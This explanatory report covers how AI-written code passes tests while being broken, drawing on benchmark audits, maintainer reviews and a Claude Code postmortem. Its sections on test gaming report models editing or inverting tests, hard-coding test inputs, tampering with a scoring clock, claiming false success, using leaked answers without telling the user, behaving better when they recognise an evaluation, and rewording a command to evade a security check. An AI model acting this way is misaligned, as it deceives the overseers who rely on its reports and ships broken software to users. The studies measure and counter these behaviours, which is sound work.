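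The 170 cases are 16.5% of the 1,030 results. Some of the 1,030 had failed the functional checks, so the share among passing patches must have been higher. Neither figure applies to ordinary software work, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks that focused on security and picked the later ones to explore patterns they had seen in the earlier ones. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024. The verdicts are open to some dispute as well. A second researcher separately judged 35 of the flagged cases and agreed on 28 about whether the weakness was clear, partial or absent.

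The seven systems often failed in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three systems left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. The shared model is a likely reason, although the systems also shared the tasks and much of the prompt wording. Most of the multi-agent cases involved an AI reviewer, which rarely objected to the vulnerability. The 170 cases exclude any vulnerability that a reviewer caught and had repaired, so they don't measure how good such reviewers are.

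### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who approve changes to a project. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

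Maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing pull requests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. Maintainers differ in taste and a project's standards change, so they would reject some patches regardless of quality. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

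On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. The model with a raw rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

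Maintainers sometimes refuse code that works. The maintainers gave one of three reasons for refusing a patch: it failed to solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons indicate false passes that matter to users. A badly written patch may run for years without anyone outside the team noticing, although it can make the next change harder.

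METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall percentage, so its "half" doesn't measure how many patches were functionally broken. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed and drew complaints only about quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Claude models.

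METR also asked how far each patch had come towards being acceptable, and tried counting every patch above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human fixes reached that mark. The models' scores were still only about half what the automated grader had given them, so the maintainers were not rejecting patches just for minor problems.

METR's main caveat is that each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor normally reads the comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the rejected patches, and it does not present the result as a limit on what agents can do. The caveat matters less for a company that releases whatever passes its tests, because a first attempt that passes is released without revision.

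The reviews were unrealistic in other ways. The bug reports were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

The FrontierCode benchmark includes maintainers' standards in its grading. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) explains that the maintainers wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would not merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check some criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability,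 so the grading has some of the weaknesses of AI judges.

Blockers also include problems that don't break the program. One task was to add a function that would print all of a program's warnings. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of this warning will go there, and the maintainer had made this a blocker.

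When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1, which followed, as combining hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. Cognition released version 2.0 in October, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The benchmark changed between June and November, so the two sets of scores don't measure progress over that period.

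The model's 49.1% score reflects points lost on patches that failed ordinary tests, patches with a blocker of any kind, and good patches marked down slightly for style, so it doesn't mean that half of the model's passing patches are bad. Lu and colleagues do compare false passes, and report that FrontierCode's rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. But elsewhere in the same post, they apply the 81% figure to grading errors of both kinds.

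### Sound changes that the tests reject

OpenAI's two audits in 2026 mostly found the opposite error, in which tests reject correct changes. In February, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

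In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was to add a new feature. The task description didn't name any function, but the tests tried to load one called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the task description. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs. The task description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

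The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a good model is more likely to keep failing tasks with unfair tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, so if all the unaudited tasks were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

METR found that false rejections were rare on the same benchmark. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Both results can be right because they measure different things. OpenAI looked at the tasks where unfair tests were most likely and counted those whose tests could reject a correct solution. METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would have accepted, and many patches that fail an unfair test also have other faults.

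OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. The patch works in such cases, but the pass makes the model look better than it would be on a company's private code, which it has never seen.

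OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Verdent's *What Is SWE-bench Pro* dates to July 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and experienced engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

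Most of the problems were overly strict tests and vague or misleading task descriptions, which mainly cause false rejections. Weak tests, which let wrong code through, were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the researchers and their agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Models can still pass broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of Pro's tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

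The low figures for weak tests seem to conflict with the finding that 29.2% of Pro's passing solutions were wrong. This may be partly because OpenAI's filter relied in part on records of failed attempts, and wrong solutions that pass a weak test are not recorded as failures. Reasonable tests can also miss a mistake that appears in only a few of a task's solutions. Those solutions pass, but few reviewers would call the task broken.

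Datacurve audited Pro's tests on 30 tasks, using an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct. By that measure, the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. VentureBeat gives the corresponding rates for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, as 1.1% and 0.3%. The figures for Pro also need independent support, because Datacurve was comparing its benchmark with a rival and its 0.3% is so far from the later result. OpenAI's audit gives some support for false rejections being the more common error on Pro.

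### Why the figures do not make one rate

The studies count different things:

| Source | What the figure is a share of | Figure | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Passing AI patches, SWE-bench Lite | About 5% | False pass |
| Yao and colleagues | Passing AI solutions, five benchmarks | 34.4% | False pass |
| Xie and colleagues | Accepted contest programs by people | 2.9% | False pass |
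| Bai and colleagues | All AI results, passing or not | 16.5% | False pass (security) |
| METR | Passing AI pull requests | About half | False passes and poor quality |
| OpenAI, Verified | Tasks that o3 often failed | 59.4% | False rejection |
| OpenAI, Pro | All public tasks | About 30% | Mostly false rejection |
| Datacurve, Pro | Unclear | 8.5% and 24% | False pass and false rejection |

Yu and colleagues found 26 under-tested tasks in Verified, but 84% of the patches that had passed those tasks' tests were correct. A weak test lets a wrong patch through only when the patch contains a mistake the test doesn't check for, so the share of tasks with weak tests is not a measure of how many passing patches are wrong.

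A single test suite's error rate can differ greatly from the share of passing changes that are broken. Datacurve's figures could mean that Pro's tests accept 8.5% of wrong solutions and reject 24% of correct ones. By the formula given earlier, if 20% of the submitted solutions are wrong, then 2.7% of the passing ones are wrong. That share rises to 10% if half of the submitted solutions are wrong, and to 31% if 80% are. The 8.5% could instead be the share of all solutions that are wrong but pass. If about half of all solutions pass, 17% of the passing ones would then be wrong.

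Averaging false passes with false rejections would make even less sense, because a false rejection takes up a developer's time, while a false pass lets a broken change reach users.

None of these samples is a random selection of the changes that companies release. Most of the benchmark patches went through one set of tests for one task, with no reviewer, later round of testing or canary release, so companies that use those stages may let fewer broken changes through. On the other hand, benchmark tasks usually come with a written description and tests chosen to check the work, and many everyday changes have neither.

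## What happens when the AI writes the tests or works to satisfy them?

When a change comes with no tests, the agent that writes the code often writes the tests too. If it misunderstands the task, it can build the same mistake into both, and the tests will pass. Whoever wrote the tests, an agent can also write code that passes them without completing the task. The team sees passing tests in both cases, but the two problems have different causes and remedies.

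### The same mistake in the code and the tests

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to add the rule "returns are free for 30 days". The shop means 30 days from delivery, but the agent counts from the order date. It then writes a test in which a customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 8 March and sends it back on 5 April. That is 35 days after the order, so the test checks that the shop charges for the return. The code does charge, so the test passes, even though the customer sent the parcel back 28 days after delivery and the return should have been free.

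The agent's tests can still catch some mistakes. If it had typed 3 instead of 30 in the code, a test of a return after 20 days would have caught the typo. But the agent based every expected result on the same reading of the rule that it used in the code, so more of these tests wouldn't catch the wrong starting date. This is an extreme case of checks that miss the same faults. Programmers who test their own code run the same risk.

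Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) traced how five agents worked through the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. A careful agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug by failing on the faulty code, then edits the code until the test passes. The benchmark's own tests then check the result again.

The study examined these tests most closely for two agents, Agentless and SWE-Agent, each running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on GPT-4o. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of steps, while SWE-Agent lets the model choose what to do next. Agentless wrote a test for nearly every task, and SWE-Agent wrote one for 82% to 93% of them. But the tests reproduced the bug in only 41% to 57% of tasks, and a test that never failed on the faulty code can't show that a patch fixed it.

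SWE-Agent's patch passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's tests in 17% to 30% of tasks, depending on the model and the method of counting. For Agentless, the figure was 4% to 5%. Ceka and colleagues credit Agentless's fixed testing steps for the lower rate. However, Agentless's patches also passed its own tests less often, which left fewer opportunities for a false pass. Its tests may therefore not have been much more accurate.

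Shared misreadings probably explain only some of these cases. An agent may have understood the bug but tested too little, as with the seaborn patch that handled missing values in both lists but not in only one. The count also includes patches that fixed the bug but broke something else, which a test of the bug alone wouldn't detect. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better tests.

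Asking for more tests may not help. Ceka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 40 tests for each of 50 bug reports. At the best setting, 46% of the tests reproduced the bug, but for 11 of the 50 reports, no test at any setting did. If every test had an independent 46% chance of success, 40 failures in a row would almost never happen (0.54⁴⁰ is about 2 in 100 billion). The researchers blame vague bug reports, on which the model kept repeating the same faulty logic.

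Giving the model more information worked better. When the researchers told it which files and functions probably contained the bug, successful tests rose from 614 to 697 out of 1,500. The model also wrote at least one working test for seven bugs that it had previously failed to reproduce in 30 attempts.

Agents also choose which of a project's existing tests to run, and they often choose badly. One agent, MASAI, ran at least one of the test files that the benchmark considered relevant in only 4% of cases. Agentless did so in 45% of cases, and AutoCodeRover, which runs all the tests by default, in 100%. An agent can therefore truthfully report that the existing tests pass after running only tests unrelated to its change. The fact that an agent submitted its work is even weaker evidence that the change is correct. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models, in which one model submitted a solution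 every time, but an external check found that it had solved only 44% of its tasks.

### Stand-ins and weakened tests

Mocks are stand-ins that a test uses in place of real components. Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for them in more than 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of edits, from 2025 for *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* The commits came from 2,168 open-source projects that contained configuration files for AI coding agents, and 48,563 of them named an agent as author or co-author.

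Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of other commits. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Multiplying these shares shows that about 8% of all agent commits added mocks, compared with about 3% of other commits, partly because agents changed tests more often.

The comparison doesn't show that agents use mocks more than people would for the same work. Agents were more active in newly created projects, whose tests may need more mocks anyway. The gap was a little smaller, at 36% to 28%, in projects where agents did a larger share of the work. Some of the "other" commits must contain AI-written code, because a developer can save an agent's work under their own name. Hora and Robbes did not measure whether the tests with mocks missed more faults, and many mocks are sensible, such as one that keeps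 a test from charging a real credit card.

It is less clear how often agents weaken existing tests in ordinary projects. Hora and Robbes count commits that change test files without separating those that add checks from those that delete them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) cite a developer's online complaint that an AI assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug behind the failing tests. One complaint doesn't establish a rate, but in their own experiments models altered tests even when explicitly told not to.

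Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood the problem or was trying to get past the tests. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, an opinion article by Russinovich and Hanselman in Communications of the ACM, describes a program that crashed because of a race condition, a timing fault like the one behind the shop's double discount. The agent added a short delay. A delay can make such a crash too rare to show up in tests, but the fault remains, and an inexperienced developer might accept the fix.

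The agent could not properly explain the delay, and when the engineer challenged it, it admitted that its reasoning was wrong. That admission is weak evidence about what had gone wrong, because agents will also abandon correct reasoning when someone objects. The article, by two senior figures at Microsoft, reports dozens of similar examples from several projects. In some, agents claimed success on code with serious bugs, and in others they wrote code that worked for particular tests and little else. The article uses these examples to argue that companies must keep training junior developers, and does not estimate how common such failures are.

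### How training can teach test gaming

Test gaming means making a check pass without doing the work it was meant to verify. An agent may alter the test, write code that works only for the inputs the test uses, or interfere with how the test compares results. AI researchers often call this cheating or reward hacking. Both terms describe what the model does, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

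Developers train models to program partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a trick that passes the tests scores as high as a real solution.

Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 2% of the time, a trick passes 90% of the time, and the model tries the trick in only 5 of every 100 attempts. On average, the trick produces 4.5 passes and the 95 honest attempts produce 1.9, so about 70% of the rewarded attempts are tricks. Training then makes the trick more common, which increases that share. On an easier task, where honest attempts pass 80% of the time, tricks would make up less than 6% of the rewarded attempts. If a task's tests reject every correct solution, all of the rewarded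 attempts are tricks.

The problem is older than language models. Zhong and colleagues describe a 1998 case in which a program searched for ways to land a simulated aircraft. It found that a large enough force would overflow the simulator's arithmetic and count as zero, which gave it a perfect score. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on simple tasks with exploitable scoring. The models went on to game more complex tasks, and sometimes changed the code that calculated their reward.

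Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some training tasks in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. The model then showed related behaviour in computer tasks that had not been part of its training. Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks and removed the affected ones from later training runs. The case shows that a faulty reward can change a model's behaviour outside the tasks that contain it, although the other tasks here were similar.

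### Tests that no honest solution can pass

By 2025, evaluators were regularly catching models gaming their tests. METR reported in June that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had gamed its research-engineering tasks, in one case by tampering with the clock used for scoring. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 included an evaluation on impossible tasks. An evaluator who finds gamed solutions on an ordinary benchmark doesn't know how many others went unnoticed.

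Zhong and colleagues got around this by making the tests contradict the task. For the leap-year function, the description would give the correct rule while a test required 1900 to be a leap year. A correct function fails that test, so a model that passes has not followed the description. The pass rate therefore measures gaming directly, and the ideal rate is zero.

The researchers built the tasks from two existing benchmarks, using 103 difficult short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks involving large, real codebases from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original check and adds another that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that neither the developers' own fix nor an empty patch could pass. They could not check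 the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. They had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and the average across all eight models in the study was 38%.

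Models gamed the tests much less on short problems. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. On SWE-bench, models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes some understanding of the code, which is harder to gain in a difficult task.

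Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of techniques. In one task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed a check to require the opposite result and left a comment justifying the change.

A pass proves that the code or the tests depart from the description, but the reason is sometimes unclear. One task asked for a fix to Django's database settings, where an old option name and its replacement could both be present. The description implied that the new name should take priority, but the altered test required the old one. Claude Opus 4.1 prioritized the old name, citing backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have misunderstood the task.

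An AI monitor accepted that explanation. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 review records of the agents' work. The monitors recognised 86% to 89% of the gamed solutions to LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% of those to SWE-bench tasks. An AI reviewer of a large codebase could therefore miss many gamed solutions, even with the full record of how the agent reached them.

### Clearer instructions, hidden tests and permission to stop

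On short problems, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models gamed the tests. When instructed to implement the function and pass all the tests without modifying them, GPT-5 gamed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. When instructed to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not shape its code to pass, it gamed 1%. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The models' scores on the original, solvable problems did not change by a statistically significant amount.

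Clearer instructions helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Most company codebases are more like those in SWE-bench than a short contest problem, so clearer instructions in the prompt are unlikely to be enough.

Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming almost to zero. The few remaining passes mostly came from solutions broad enough to satisfy unexpected tests. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, because honest agents use tests to learn what the software should do. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. This worked well against gaming by Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it did not prevent models from writing code specifically for the test inputs.

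OpenAI's models responded most to an explicit option to stop. The researchers told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could end the run by submitting a short message asking for human help. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option did little harm on solvable tasks, though a company that uses it needs someone to answer the requests.

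Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the gaming rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Many coding agents work this way, editing code and rerunning the tests until they pass.

### Rates in 2026 models

Anthropic's models have improved since then, though they still game tests. *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often two models did so on a set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview gamed the tests on 37.5% of the problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 gamed them on 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to. The problems and prompts may differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 54%.

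In its September card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in cheating on training tasks at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The model was also less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it had finished a task. When its coding environment leaked the answers, it used them without telling the user at about the same rate as earlier models, though at a much lower rate than Claude Opus 5.

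Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did better still in one early test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt a model to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. Some of the 10% looked like grader errors at first, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered to what the solution did.

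In one of these tasks, peralice added a sentence at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the sentence because it seemed likely to have the clearest effect.

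This sensitivity makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model may behave well mainly when it recognises a test. peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a flawed task from TerminalBench 4.0, an ordinary benchmark of work in a computer terminal, with the target score raised to make honest success difficult. This time the model did exploit the flaws. peralice tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

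Anthropic found signs of the same sensitivity in Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour contained evidence that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantial choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much, or in which direction, this changes what the model does. The audit covers behaviour in general, so the 43% does not measure how often the model games tests.

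### From benchmarks to ordinary work

An agent that games the tests on 50% of impossible tasks won't necessarily do so on half of its ordinary ones, because most ordinary tests allow an honest solution. If a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, and the agent cannot pass the tests honestly in 50 of them, the company gets 25 gamed changes at a gaming rate of 50% and 5 at a rate of 10%.

The number of such tasks matters as much as the model's gaming rate, and it could be much higher than 50. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks to be broken, often because their tests were too strict. An agent may also be unable to pass a sound test because the task is too hard for it.

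The calculation also leaves out gaming on tasks that the agent could have solved. Zhong and colleagues also ran their AI monitors on passing solutions to the original benchmark tasks. They read some of the flagged solutions and found that most were gamed. The agents had permission to edit the tests in this experiment, as they often do in a developer's own copy of a project.

Gaming a correct test would usually harm users more than gaming an incorrect one. If a test wrongly requires 1900 to be a leap year, an agent could write a correct function and add an exception for 1900, which leaves every other year correct. If the test is correct but the task is too hard for the agent, an exception for the test's inputs can hide that the function fails on every other input. ImpossibleBench measures how readily a model games incorrect tests, which is usually the less harmful case.

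The main ImpossibleBench figures came from the strictest prompt, and everyday instructions may also be looser than that. A developer who types "make the tests pass" doesn't tell the agent that a test might be wrong or that it is allowed to stop.

Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, which includes staff work and evaluation runs, and found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a faulty security check was blocking the model's commands, and the model reworded a command so that the check would not detect it. Another safeguard stopped the command.

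This figure includes only what the automated monitoring detected, and it is not a rate of test gaming. It is also measured per completion, which is a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish a task. At 200 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of tasks.

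## Which changes passed every check and then failed in production?

Companies seldom publish enough about a failed release to show which checks it had passed. The fullest public account concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse at writing and editing software. On 23 April the company published a postmortem, its own analysis of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

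| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

All three were AI-product changes. They altered the settings, code and instructions around the models and left the models themselves alone.

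### A drop that the evaluations had shown

Reasoning effort controls how long a model thinks before it acts. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model was much faster on most tasks at medium effort and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made medium the default.

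Complaints began soon afterwards. Anthropic first added a startup notice and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the higher default.

Anthropic's evaluations did show a drop from this change, but people at the company decided that the extra speed was worth it and misjudged what users would accept. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is therefore not quite right to conclude that the evaluations failed to catch any of the three problems.

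A small drop in the average can also hide a large drop on hard tasks. Suppose medium effort does as well as high effort on 90% of tasks, but its success rate is 30 points lower on the hardest 10%. The average falls by only 3 points, but a developer who works mainly on hard problems sees a drop close to 30 points. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by difficulty, so we can't tell whether this happened.

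### Reasoning that kept disappearing

The second change contained an ordinary programming bug. When a developer sends Claude Code a message, the program sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches a processed copy of the conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it all again for each message. The copy expires after a period without activity, and the model then has to reprocess everything, which uses up part of the customer's allowance. InfoQ quotes Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who said that in an extreme case, a single message sent after an hour's break in a conversation of 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text) could use a significant share of that allowance.

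Anthropic wanted to make the first message after a long break cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to drop the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Instead, it kept dropping reasoning with every later message until the session ended.

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks Claude Code to fix the returns rule, and it works out that the 30 days run from delivery. When she sends another message after a two-hour lunch, the program drops the morning's reasoning, as intended. The model then reasons about which files to edit, but from her next message on, the program keeps only the latest block of reasoning. The agent continues editing with less and less record of why it made its earlier choices. Real users described it as forgetful and repetitive. The repeated clearing also meant the cached copy no longer matched the conversation,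 which Anthropic believes is why other users were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews. It had also passed unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which check the whole program), and further automated verification. Anthropic's staff had used the software in their own work without noticing the fault.

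Anthropic doesn't describe the tests, but a reasonable one could have missed the fault. For example, a test might leave a session idle, send one message and confirm that the old reasoning was gone. The faulty code would pass because the fault appears only from the second message onwards.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queueing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version didn't see it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

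The company calls idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in them than in fresh ones. He had 11 open when he wrote *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as the postmortem, and had already closed dozens more. He is only one heavy user, but a situation that is rare in a company's tests can be routine for a customer.

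### Would a newer AI reviewer have caught it?

After finding the bug, Anthropic ran its AI review tool, Code Review, on the pull requests that had introduced it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a test on one bug that Anthropic already knew about. The company doesn't say how many times it ran each model, or how many correct changes Opus 4.7 would have flagged at the same settings. False alarms matter here because a reviewer that flags every change would also have caught this bug.

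Access to more code may have mattered as much as the newer model. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the reasoning feature and the service that receives Claude Code's requests, so a reviewer who saw only one of these might have found nothing wrong. Anthropic responded by letting Code Review read additional repositories.

### An instruction to write less

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no drop in any of the evaluations it ran, and released the instruction with the model on 16 April.

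During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

The first set of evaluations may have contained the wrong tasks or too few of them. Detecting a 3-percentage-point drop can take more than a thousand tasks, as with the reworded support chatbot. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its evaluations contained or whether its 3% figure is in percentage points.

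A company that runs many evaluations can also make the opposite mistake and blame a harmless change, because scores sometimes drop by chance. If it runs ten independent evaluations of a harmless change, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant drop by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models. Removing one line also had little downside, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

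### Users noticed first

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. From 26 March to 7 April, two of the changes were live at once and each affected different sessions, so users described different symptoms depending on when and how they worked.

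According to InfoQ, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes. She found that Claude had reasoned less over time and had become more likely to start editing code before studying it. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

A fault in a coding agent can also affect software that other companies release. A team that used Claude Code during those weeks probably received more broken changes than before. Its tests stayed the same, so more broken changes would have passed them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many reached production this way.

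Most of the remedies that Anthropic promised address a specific failure. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model separately for every change to the standing instructions, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. The length limit was written with Opus 4.7 in mind but had also applied to two older models. Anthropic will gradually release any change that might make the product less intelligent, with soak periods in which it watches the change for some time before going further. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, takes this as an admission that such changes had previously gone out without a staged release.

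paddo compares the case with a 2025 update from OpenAI that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter its users and agree with them. That update also passed its tests. There, however, people who tried the model beforehand had said that it felt wrong, and OpenAI released it anyway.

### Amazon's outages

On 5 March 2026, an outage of about six hours on Amazon's shopping site left customers unable to check out, see prices or open their accounts. Downdetector, which collects outage reports, received more than 22,000. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the outage was one of four serious incidents on the site in a single week.

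The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carries the newspaper's report. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many other systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards.

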